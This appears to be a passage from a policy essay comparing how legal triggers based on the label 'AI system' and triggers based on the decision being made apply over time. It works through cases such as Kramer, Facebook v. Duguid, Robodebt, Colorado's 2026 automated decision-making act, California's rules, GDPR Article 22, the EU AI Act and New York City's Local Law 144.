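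1000*a*, 1000*a*(1 − *x*), 1000*ad* and 1000*d*

tools, in the order of the table. Only the last expression has no *a* in it, which is why the spread of AI leaves that rule's coverage alone.

The rule that exempts common products covers half of all AI tools at the start but only a tenth at the end, when it misses 91 of the 100 that matter most. The officials who run it could easily think it was reaching more of the market, because the number of tools on their list rises from 50 to 90. The rule's coverage is also very sensitive to the size of the exemption. If the exemption took out 94.4% of AI tools instead of 90%, the rule would cover 50 tools again, and at 99% it would cover nine.

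Drift improves the rule for AI tools that steer important decisions. The rule misses 90 tools that steer such decisions at the start but only ten at the end, because almost all of these tools then contain AI. By that point, the AI condition has little effect except to exclude those ten. Some of the ten may belong to firms that chose a simpler method to stay outside the law, as Bryson warned.

These results depend on four assumptions:

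- **AI spreads equally in both groups.** Welfare offices and lenders may keep old software for a long time. If AI reached only 30% of the important tools, the rule that requires both AI and an important decision would end up covering 30 tools instead of 90.
- **The exemption treats both groups alike.** Important tools may be more specialized than the rest. Suppose the exemption still takes out nine-tenths of all AI tools but only half of the important ones. The rule would then cover 45 important tools among its 90, instead of nine. Of the four assumptions, this one matters most to the bad result for the exemption.
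- **The number of important tools stays at 100.** Cheap assistants may lead people to score by software what they used to judge by eye. If 200 tools steered important decisions, the last rule would cover 200. That is drift too, but the rule would be growing because the use it targets had grown.
- **Everyone can tell which tools steer important decisions.** US agencies have had trouble deciding whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision. If half the users of important tools wrongly denied that their software steered anything, the last rule would reach 50 tools in practice.

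### "Computer" in the hacking law

The coverage of legal terms for technology was changing long before AI spread. In 2011 a federal appeals court had to decide whether a basic cell phone was a computer. Neil Kramer had pleaded guilty to taking a minor across state lines for sexual activity, and he had called and texted the victim on a Motorola Razr for six months. US sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence when an offender uses a "computer" to commit this kind of crime. They take the word's definition from the federal hacking law. According to the opinion in *United States v. Kramer* (FindLaw), the trial judge imposed 168 months and acknowledged that he would have chosen 140 without the computer increase.

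The hacking law's definition of "computer" includes any electronic "high speed data processing device performing logical, arithmetic, or storage functions". Kramer's phone timed his calls and stored lists of numbers, so it did both arithmetic and storage. The judges admitted that a basic phone might not be a computer in everyday speech, but they considered themselves bound by the definition. They also quoted a legal scholar's list of household goods that would qualify, including coffeemakers, microwave ovens and children's toys.

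The definition's wording stayed broad while manufacturers put processors in more and more devices. The judges cited an earlier case, *United States v. Mitra*, for the point that the definition's "effective scope" grows as more devices get "built-in intelligence". They left any correction to Congress or the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines. The Commission had once expanded another guideline because it thought the word "computer" was too narrow to capture some Internet devices, such as televisions with web access.

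The definition also excludes automated typewriters, typesetters, hand-held calculators and any "other similar device". This exclusion did little to help Kramer. According to FindLaw's text of the ruling, the judges couldn't tell what makes a typewriter similar to a calculator, and they saw few similarities between either and a modern phone. Colorado's list of calculators, databases and spell-checking could become equally hard to apply once the products on it have changed.

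A second condition kept the sentencing rule from becoming absurd, because the longer sentence applies only to an offender who used the computer to communicate directly with the minor or with someone responsible for her. Using a computer-controlled microwave doesn't count, and neither does buying her a plane ticket online. Once every phone contains a processor, the word "computer" excludes almost nothing, so the longer sentence depends almost entirely on the communication condition. Similarly, the numerical rule that required both AI and an important decision came to resemble a rule about important decisions alone.

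Whether this was a good result depends on the purpose of the longer sentence. Kramer argued that it should apply only to devices used to access the Internet. If he was right, the rule had come to cover too many devices. But if the purpose was to deter easy, private contact with a child, a basic phone allows such contact just as well as a laptop does.

### "Autodialer" in telephone law

Coverage can also widen or narrow while the wording stays the same. In 1991 Congress restricted the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, to call cell phones without the consent of the person called. It defined an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. The caller owes at least $500 in damages for each illegal call or text.

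By 2015 most calling equipment ran on software that anyone could modify. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that a device's capacity includes features that someone could add through an update. Anyone can turn a smartphone into an autodialer by installing an app, so the ruling covered ordinary smartphones. In *ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (2018), Judge Srinivasan explained that a woman who got a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texted him an invitation to a party would therefore break federal law.

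The court set aside this part of the FCC's order because of its "eye-popping sweep". Congress had been worried about some 30,000 businesses and 300,000 telephone salespeople, but the FCC's reading extended the law to hundreds of millions of ordinary callers. If a rule has come to cover a thousand times as many people as its drafters had in mind, officials should at least ask whether their reading is still right. The Kramer judges also saw that Congress might not have foreseen the result, but they thought the text was too plain to interpret more narrowly.

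Part of the problem was the FCC's assumption that a call could be illegal if the device had the capacity to act as an autodialer, even if the caller never used that capacity. Srinivasan noted that nobody in the case had challenged this assumption. A rule that covered only calls made with the autodialing function would not have applied to the party invitation, just as a rule about AI functions does not apply to the manager who never opens her AI assistant.

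The judge also suggested looking at how much work it takes to give a device the new function, which could range from flipping a switch to completely rebuilding the device. The same question could help with office software. An assistant that an administrator can turn on with one setting is closer to being part of the program than one the employer would have to buy and install.

The FCC read the definition broadly because it feared that otherwise "little or no modern dialing equipment" would meet it. The next major case, *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2021, largely confirmed this fear. Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, had received automated texts about logins to one. He argued that any equipment that stores numbers and dials them automatically is an autodialer.

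All nine justices ruled for Facebook. They held that an autodialer must be able to use a random or sequential number generator, and Facebook's system worked from a stored list. Justice Sotomayor wrote, in a passage reprinted by Law & Crime, that Duguid's reading would have covered "virtually all modern cell phones". Law Street Media's *SCOTUS Rules in Facebook’s Favor in Text Message TCPA Suit* also quotes her as writing that Duguid's "quarrel is with Congress".

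Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, says number generators of this kind are becoming obsolete. Newer predictive dialers call people from a list and use an algorithm to predict when a sales agent will be free. The definition doesn't cover those without such a generator, although the people they call can't tell the difference. Within six years, the same 1991 wording went from potentially covering every smartphone to excluding much of the equipment that telemarketers use.

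The legal term "computer" came to cover more devices and "autodialer" fewer, probably because of how Congress defined them. Congress defined a computer by very general functions, which more and more devices came to perform. The Supreme Court read the definition of an autodialer as requiring one particular technique, and the industry moved to others. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule about drafting, but they suggest what to expect from definitions of AI. The OECD's definition, which refers to inference and broad types of output, will probably cover more products over time. A definition tied to a technique, such as supervised learning, is more likely to miss new products as developers adopt other techniques.

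### "Model" in bank supervision

Since 2011, bank regulators had expected banks to test and monitor their "models", such as the formulas that estimate whether borrowers will repay. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced that guidance and its definition of a model. This isn't drift in the strict sense, because officials rewrote the text. But a bank's internal policy might refer to models "as defined by the regulators", and its coverage would then change without anyone at the bank editing it.

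The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it, and "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". The coverage of this spreadsheet exclusion should change less than that of Colorado's or the EU's, because it applies to the calculation rather than the program. A sum is still simple arithmetic after a vendor adds an AI assistant to the spreadsheet program, and a default-risk model that a bank builds in the same spreadsheet would still count as a model.

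A footnote excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI, which carries out tasks in several steps by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. The regulators excluded a technology for being new, while the European Commission counts long use as a reason to exclude one. If a bank scores borrowers with logistic regression and has a chatbot summarize their files, the American guidance covers only the regression. The EU's definition clearly covers the chatbot, and the bank could at least argue that it leaves out the regression.

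The footnote makes some sense. Banks following the guidance compare a model's estimates with what later happened, which works well for a probability of default but badly for a paragraph of text. Applying rules to tools they weren't written for could create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. The footnote's consequences are also limited, because the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators say they won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover, and they can act against unsafe practices.

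But novelty is a poor basis for a lasting exclusion, because generative AI will stop being novel and the footnote will still exclude it until somebody changes the text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the office that supervises national banks, announced that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Meanwhile, a bank could take its lending tool outside the guidance by replacing a regression with a chatbot that recommends which loans to approve, even if it makes the same loans to the same people.

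## Triggers based on the decision being made

A rule with a decision trigger applies regardless of the technique used. A rule about loan decisions, for example, would cover that bank before and after it replaced its regression with a chatbot, because the bank is still deciding who gets a loan. The best-known example of a system that the label "AI system" can miss is an Australian scheme whose central calculation was a division by 26.

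### Robodebt

From mid-2016 until late 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. Payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly figures. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If the result was higher than the income they had reported, the welfare agency asked them to explain the difference, and billed them if they couldn't. Some people had to search for payslips from several years earlier.

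Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Suppose instead that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 with no income. She has earned A$26,000 in the year, so the software treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$200 (the real rules were more complicated), the software concludes that the agency overpaid her by

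13 × 0.5 × (26,000/26 − 200) = A$5,200.

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

A trigger based on the label "AI system" would probably not have covered this software. People wrote the rule it followed, so it would fall outside the EU's definition of an AI system, and the White House's instructions to US agencies also exclude software of this kind. It would clearly meet only a very broad definition, such as a literal reading of the one in ISO/IEC 22989.

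A decision trigger might not have stopped Robodebt either. The income averaging was already unlawful under Australian social security law, and government lawyers had warned about it before the scheme began. Officials who ignored that warning could have ignored another rule. But if the agency had been required to explain each decision, people would at least have learned that it had estimated their fortnightly income from a yearly total, and many could have spotted the mistake at once.

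### Colorado drops the words "artificial intelligence"

Colorado has tried both kinds of trigger. Its 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, applied to a "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning one that made a consequential decision about someone or was a substantial factor in making one. The act's definition of AI closely followed the OECD's. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the act was meant to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems.

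The 2024 act never took effect. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) describes delays, false starts and court challenges, after which the legislature replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189. The governor signed the new act on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The new act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

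The new act covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), whether or not the software is AI. Lawmakers covered more technology but made the duties much lighter. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the requirements they dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments. Most of the remaining duties concern disclosure. An employer must post a notice that it uses ADMT, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

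This exchange makes sense because a posted notice costs an employer much less than an impact assessment, so covering too many tools does less harm. But because Colorado's duties are light, its experience won't show whether a decision trigger can work with heavy duties.

### Four tests in order

Software is "covered ADMT" only if it passes four tests. The table applies them to the case of the hiring manager who had an assistant rank 200 applicants, and gives an example of something that fails each test.

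| Test | The manager's AI ranking | Fails at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The technology processes personal data | Yes, it reads the applications | A program that sets the rent for an empty apartment from local prices |
| Someone uses its output to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual | Yes | A chart of average pay by department |
| The decision is consequential and falls in a covered domain | Yes, employment | Software that chooses who sees a job advertisement |
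| The output materially influences the decision | Probably | A tool that only formats the interview invitations |

Colorado's act covers decisions in seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Exemptions narrow its reach. The act treats insurers as complying if they are subject to an existing state law on their algorithms, and it exempts most health-care organizations except when they make decisions about jobs. It also excludes advertising and search from the decisions it covers. An employer could therefore use software to show a vacancy only to people under 40 without triggering the act, although discrimination law would still apply.

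To have *material influence*, an output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and it must also affect the outcome. An output can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose the manager gives the assistant's ranking a lot of weight, but one applicant lacks a license that the job requires by law. The ranking was a real factor in how she thought about him, but she would have rejected him wherever he ranked, so it arguably didn't affect the outcome.

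A Colorado version of Robodebt would probably meet all four tests, but the agency could argue on several grounds that the act did not apply. The act excludes "calculators" and activities related to fraud prevention, and an agency might describe a search for overpayments as fraud prevention. It also covers only a "person doing business in Colorado", which is an unusual way to describe a welfare office. The list of domains suggests that lawmakers had public benefits in mind, but a court would have to reconcile that list with the "doing business" wording.

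### The price of a broad definition

Without the word "AI", the definition is so broad that an address book could qualify. To narrow it, lawmakers excluded fourteen named technologies, including firewalls, web hosting, databases, spell-checking and some spreadsheets.

Colorado's 2024 act had a similar list, but it exempted the listed technologies *unless* someone used them to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in making one. California's ADMT rules have a nearly identical list, which applies only if the technology doesn't replace human decision-making. The 2026 act has no such condition for thirteen of the fourteen items. *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), the AI Policy Working Group's March draft behind the act, already lacked it. If a landlord added a tenant-ranking model to a database, the 2024 act would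 have covered the database, but the 2026 act may exempt it. Restoring the condition would fix this, and firewalls would still be exempt because landlords don't use them to choose tenants.

Another exclusion covers a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. If the manager asks her assistant for a one-line summary of each application instead of a ranking, the assistant probably isn't ADMT. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's professional certificate can keep him from getting an interview, just as a low rank can.

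The exclusion for chatbots is stranger, because it depends partly on a document that the vendor writes. Technology that communicates in natural language to give people information or generate content is exempt if it meets two conditions:

1. Nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision.
2. It is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its output in a consequential decision.

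Many vendors could meet the second condition by adding a sentence to their terms. The policy doesn't have to be effective, because the chatbot is still "subject to" the policy even if the manager ignores it and uses the chatbot to rank applicants.

Whether she has then escaped the act depends on the words "by a person" in the first condition. The March draft required only that the technology not be "intended to be used" in such a decision. The final act requires that it not be "intended by a person" for that use. If "a person" includes the manager, the exemption ends when she decides to rank applicants with the chatbot. If it means only the vendor, her employer can rely on a policy that its own staff are breaking. The first reading is better because the act elsewhere uses "developer" for the company that makes the software, and because this reading stops the exemption from protecting the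 use that the policy forbids.

### When is an influence material?

The legislature allowed the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through rules. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions and asked the public to choose between them.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is too minor to count if | Its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It isn't "a substantial factor" |
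| If other factors mattered more | That alone doesn't make the output minor | The output may be minor |
| The employer can show, for example, that | The manager recorded her own judgment before she saw the ranking | She reviewed substantial other information that supported the result, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

Both versions presume that an output such as a rank or score materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker either reviewed it or had what she saw screened by it, and the decision was consistent with it. The employer can then offer contrary evidence.

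The manager's employer would have a hard time under Standard 1 because she looked at the ranking first. The employer might succeed under Standard 2 if she then read the applications carefully. But if she spent an hour on all 200, she averaged 18 seconds on each, which would be difficult to call a substantial review.

The presumption works separately for each applicant, which leads to an odd result. Suppose one of the manager's two changes moved a man from ninth place to twelfth, so he missed the interview. The decision about him was not consistent with the assistant's output, so the presumption doesn't apply to him. It does apply to the woman in fifteenth place, whom the manager never considered. This makes sense if the aim is to explain what the software did, but it means the woman gets an explanation and the man may not.

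Business groups objected to the presumption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that Standard 1 could cover almost any output that a reviewer happened to agree with. The department's revised draft of October 6 adopted Standard 2 but kept the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that the presumption still confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy".

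A simple calculation supports the complaint. Suppose a reviewer and a tool each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases, even if the reviewer never lets the tool sway her. If both are right 99% of the time, they agree in about 98%. Agreement between two accurate judges is therefore weak evidence that one influenced the other.

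Still, one side has to bear the burden of proof, and a presumption that the employer can rebut with its own records puts it on the side that has the evidence. A rejected applicant can't find out whether the manager read his application before or after she saw his rank, but the employer can have the manager write down her own view before she sees the rank. Crenshaw acknowledges that the October draft also made rebuttal easier by accepting consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence recorded at the time.

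SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, wanted a different limit. It asked the department to recognize that software that only sorts cases for human review doesn't materially influence a decision. For example, a bank's program might approve 80% of loan applications automatically and send the rest to an employee. The program rejects no one if the employee reviews each application from scratch, but she may read them more suspiciously because she knows the program didn't approve them. Sorting is harmless only if the reviewer doesn't know why she received the application, or if someone has checked that knowing doesn't affect her decisions.

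Another of the Chamber's requests would remove much of the reason for a decision trigger. Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that tools applying "deterministic, pre-set human criteria", such as eligibility thresholds, are not covered ADMT because they exercise no discretion of their own, but neither did Robodebt's software. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), suggested that such tools are covered. In one of its examples, an organization refuses a home buyer a grant because covered ADMT found her income to be above a $75,000 limit.

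The Chamber's request rests partly on a sound argument. If a program only compares a correct income with a published limit, a notice that the decision was automated adds little to the statement that the income was too high. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the error occurred earlier, when the software calculated the income. An exemption limited to comparing undisputed facts with a published limit would address the Chamber's concern without exempting systems like Robodebt.

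Consumer advocates thought the rules were already too weak. EPIC, a privacy group, testified at the October 26 hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect.

Under the August draft, a company would also break the disclosure rule if it couldn't accurately give the principal reasons for the ADMT's influence on an adverse outcome. Saying that the applicant didn't meet "internal standards" would not be enough, and if a score was one of the main reasons, the company would have to reveal it. The manager's assistant can write a reason for each of her 190 rejected applicants, but a language model's account of its ranking may not match what produced the ranking. Under a strict reading of the draft, her employer could safely use the assistant only if it had another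 way to find the reasons, such as telling the assistant to score fixed criteria and then adding up the scores itself.

### California's higher threshold

California's regulations, which the state's privacy agency wrote under an existing privacy law, require businesses to comply from the same day as Colorado's act. They apply only if technology replaces human decision-making or *substantially* replaces it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

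- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The manager clearly has the authority. If she also understands the ranking and has studied the applications, California's rules don't cover her employer, even if the ranking changed her mind about several people. They do cover it if she approves the list without reading anything else. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, told Colorado that a "non-de minimis factor" is a significantly lower threshold than California's. Standard 2 narrows this gap because its tests of authority, understanding and other information reviewed closely resemble California's three conditions.

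California's threshold had been lower too. The agency's late-2024 draft covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, which included using its output as a key factor. In May 2025 the agency's board removed that wording, and the official estimate of the first-year cost to businesses fell from about $834 million to about $143 million. The board also took behavioral advertising out of the rules, among other changes, so the higher threshold doesn't account for the whole reduction. But the figures show why the wording of this test attracts so much lobbying.

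California's rules require more of the businesses they cover than Colorado's act does. According to Zweifel-Keegan, these businesses must generally let people opt out of ADMT or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, although some hiring tools are exempt if they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. The rules cover only companies above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's act has no size limit and includes nonprofits. California's rules also don't cover public benefits, so they wouldn't apply to a system like Robodebt.

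Under California's test, companies can design a review process in advance and know whether it qualifies, whereas Colorado's presumption depends on how each decision turns out. But California's test no longer covers an influential tool once a competent person reviews its output. A ranking can be wrong in the same way for thousands of applicants, and reviewers who see one file at a time would have trouble noticing.

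### Europe's older rule and the SCHUFA score

The European Union has had a decision trigger since 2018. Article 22 of its general data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article doesn't mention AI. Companies may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents, but they need safeguards. If the basis is a contract or consent, the safeguards include a chance to have a human step in.

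The word "solely" in Article 22 appears to set an even higher threshold than California's. A company could try to avoid the article by having a person approve each result, or by splitting the work so that one company produces a score and another makes the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the second arrangement in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after getting her credit score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained the general method but kept the details secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

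The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Under the ruling, the duty to explain can fall on the company that has the information. The Court's reasoning did not depend on whether the score came from a neural network, a regression or a table of points.

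Lenders can still argue after the ruling about how strongly they draw on a score. The ruling also leaves Article 22 narrower than Colorado's act. If the hiring manager really weighs each application, the ranking isn't the sole basis for her decision, and a court could treat the ranking itself as the decision only if it found that she relied on it heavily.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

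The EU's AI Act combines both approaches. Software must first meet the definition of an AI system, and the main duties then apply if its intended purpose is on a list of high-risk uses. (A separate route covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and lifts.) The list has eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services and benefits;
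- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

One entry covers systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits. Robodebt reclaimed benefits, but software that divides income by 26 isn't an AI system, so it would never be checked against the list. This is the clearest case of the "AI system" label excluding software that the second filter would have caught.

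Article 6(3) then takes some listed systems out again. A system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't "materially influence" a decision, and if it does one of four kinds of work. In hiring, these might look like this:

| Exempt kind of work | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Converting applications to one file format |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Polishing interview notes the manager has written |
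| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human reviews the result properly | Flagging that she marked the last fifty applicants more harshly than the first fifty |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating applications before she reads them |

The exception never applies to a system that *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is profiling, so a product sold for that purpose is high-risk even if a manager carefully checks every result. On this point the AI Act is stricter than California's rules, under which the manager's checking could take the tool out of scope. It is also easier to apply than Colorado's rules, under which the employer could dispute how much the tool influenced the decision.

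The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amendments that lawmakers agreed that year moved this date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. For those sixteen extra months, the employer must support its staff's AI literacy because its software counts as an "AI system", but the high-risk duties for software that ranks job applicants do not apply. The European Commission also missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for guidelines with practical examples of which uses are high-risk, so companies had less help applying Article 6(3) than the Act provided for.

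The next table compares how the laws apply to an agency that averages incomes, as Robodebt did, and to the manager who has an assistant rank applicants, reads some of the applications and changes two places in the ranking.

| Law | Must the software be AI? | Robodebt-style averaging | The manager's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (never in effect) | Yes | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
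| Colorado, 2026 | No | Probably covered, if no exclusion applies | Presumed covered, unless the chatbot exclusion applies |
| California | No | Not covered | Depends on how carefully she reviewed the applications |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Covered, if no official reviewed the result | Probably not, unless she relied on it heavily |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not covered | Covered if the vendor intended it for hiring; otherwise arguable |

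### Tools with no fixed use

The main objection to decision triggers, suggested by the last cell of the table, is that nobody can say when an office assistant is sold whether it will make important decisions. The same product can rank job applicants and plan a party. Its vendor usually can't see what each customer does with it, and often shouldn't, because the files are confidential.

This is a serious problem for rules that classify products, such as the EU's AI Act. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended, and the maker of a general assistant can leave hiring out of its documentation. Article 25 partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The manager's employer could then have to produce technical documentation and run a risk-management system for software it didn't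 build and can't inspect. It is also unclear whether typing "rank these applicants" changes a system's intended purpose or merely uses the system.

A rule that regulates how software is used is easier to apply. In Colorado, an employer knows when it is hiring and can find out whether its managers use software to rank applicants. It doesn't need to classify the assistant as a product or consider its other uses, such as planning a party.

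The vendor's duties are correspondingly small. In Colorado, a developer must provide documentation and notices of updates only for the uses it sold the product for. The March draft would have applied its record-keeping duty to a developer with a "reasonable expectation" that its system might be used for consequential decisions, but the final act dropped those words. The narrower duty is fair to a vendor that can't see its customers' files, but too generous to one that knows personnel departments use its assistant to sort applications and doesn't mention hiring in its advertising.

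The employer is then left to explain a ranking without help from the company that built the tool. Under the act, the employer has to name the tool's developer and the data used only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information. The August draft had no such allowance for explaining the reasons for a decision. The employer can still buy a product whose vendor sells it for hiring and provides the documents, or rank people in a way that it understands. It seems reasonable to put the pressure on the employer because it chose the assistant, although a small firm may not know that it has a choice.

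These rules are harder to apply when the supply chain is longer. The August draft would require a company that builds a hiring product from another company's covered ADMT to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. The department also asked who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that the agency should have its own duties when the employer relies heavily on its ranking, because only the agency can explain the ranking.

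The remaining objection is that people will argue about what "material influence" means. They will, just as they will about "substantially replace", "draws strongly" and Washington's "a principal basis". But they also argue about what counts as AI, so the two kinds of dispute should be compared. Whether a regression "infers" is a question about words, and a rejected applicant learns nothing from the answer about how the employer treated him. To settle whether a ranking influenced the manager, someone has to find out what she read, in what order, and whether she ever disagreed with the ranking.

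The two triggers also encourage different kinds of avoidance. A company can avoid a rule triggered by a label by switching to a cruder method, as Bryson feared, and its applicants may be worse off. To avoid California's rule or Colorado's Standard 2 honestly, it has to give a knowledgeable person time to read the applications. The weakness is that an employer can decide for itself that its manager's review was independent enough. It then sends no explanation, and a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that anyone considered the question.

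## What happened when decision-based rules were applied

Employers in New York City have been making this kind of judgment about themselves since July 2023, when the city began to enforce Local Law 144. Employers that use an *automated employment decision tool* to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

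Whether Local Law 144 applies depends mainly on the decision a tool is used for, but the tool must also come from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". Under the city's rules, this means a computer helped choose the inputs and how much each one counts. The law doesn't cover the hiring manager's spreadsheet formula, because she chose the points herself, but it could cover her assistant's ranking of the 200 applicants.

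### How the city narrowed "substantially assist"

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations, in which the employer:

1. relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking, and considers nothing else;
2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
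3. uses the output to overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds.

An employer that uses a tool in any other way appears not to need an audit, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) pointed out that April.

The second situation depends on how the tool's weight compares with that of each other criterion, so an employer can need an audit for a tool that matters far less than one that needs none. An employer that gives half the weight to a tool's score and half to an interview needs no audit, because the score doesn't count for more than the interview. An employer that gives a tool 11% and splits the remaining 89% equally among nine other criteria does need one, because each of those criteria gets only about 9.9%.

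The weight a tool's score is given can also differ from its influence on the decision. Suppose an employer weights the score and years of experience equally, and every applicant has five years of experience. The score alone then determines how the applicants rank, but the employer can still say that it weighted the two equally.

The rule probably covers the hiring manager, who mostly followed the assistant's ranking. But she never wrote down how much weight she gave each consideration, so her employer could describe the ranking as one of several equal considerations, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* says the law doesn't apply to employers as long as human managers play the "predominant role". It also describes state bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

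### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the audits that employers had posted. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

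| Employers | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers are low, but a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The employer may have no such tool, or may use one in a way the rule doesn't cover. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Notices are even harder to count, because an employer can send them by email after someone applies. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where the public can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law.

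A short formula shows the difficulty. Let *q* be the share of employers whose tools the law covers, *r* the share of those that accept that it does, and *v* the share of those that then post an audit where a visitor can find it. If nobody posts an audit without having to, the share of employers with a visible audit is

*q* × *r* × *v* = 14/267, or about 5%.

The study's count doesn't establish the compliance rate, which depends on how many employers use tools the law covers. If 10% do, about half of them comply, but if 60% do, fewer than one in ten comply. Some employers may also post audits the law doesn't require, and one published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

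The emails to employers produced some evidence about *q* and *r*. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. This suggests that many of those that didn't reply also think they aren't covered, but 26 replies are too few to generalize from, and nobody checked whether the 23 were right. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. If others did the same, the law changed their behavior without producing any audits.

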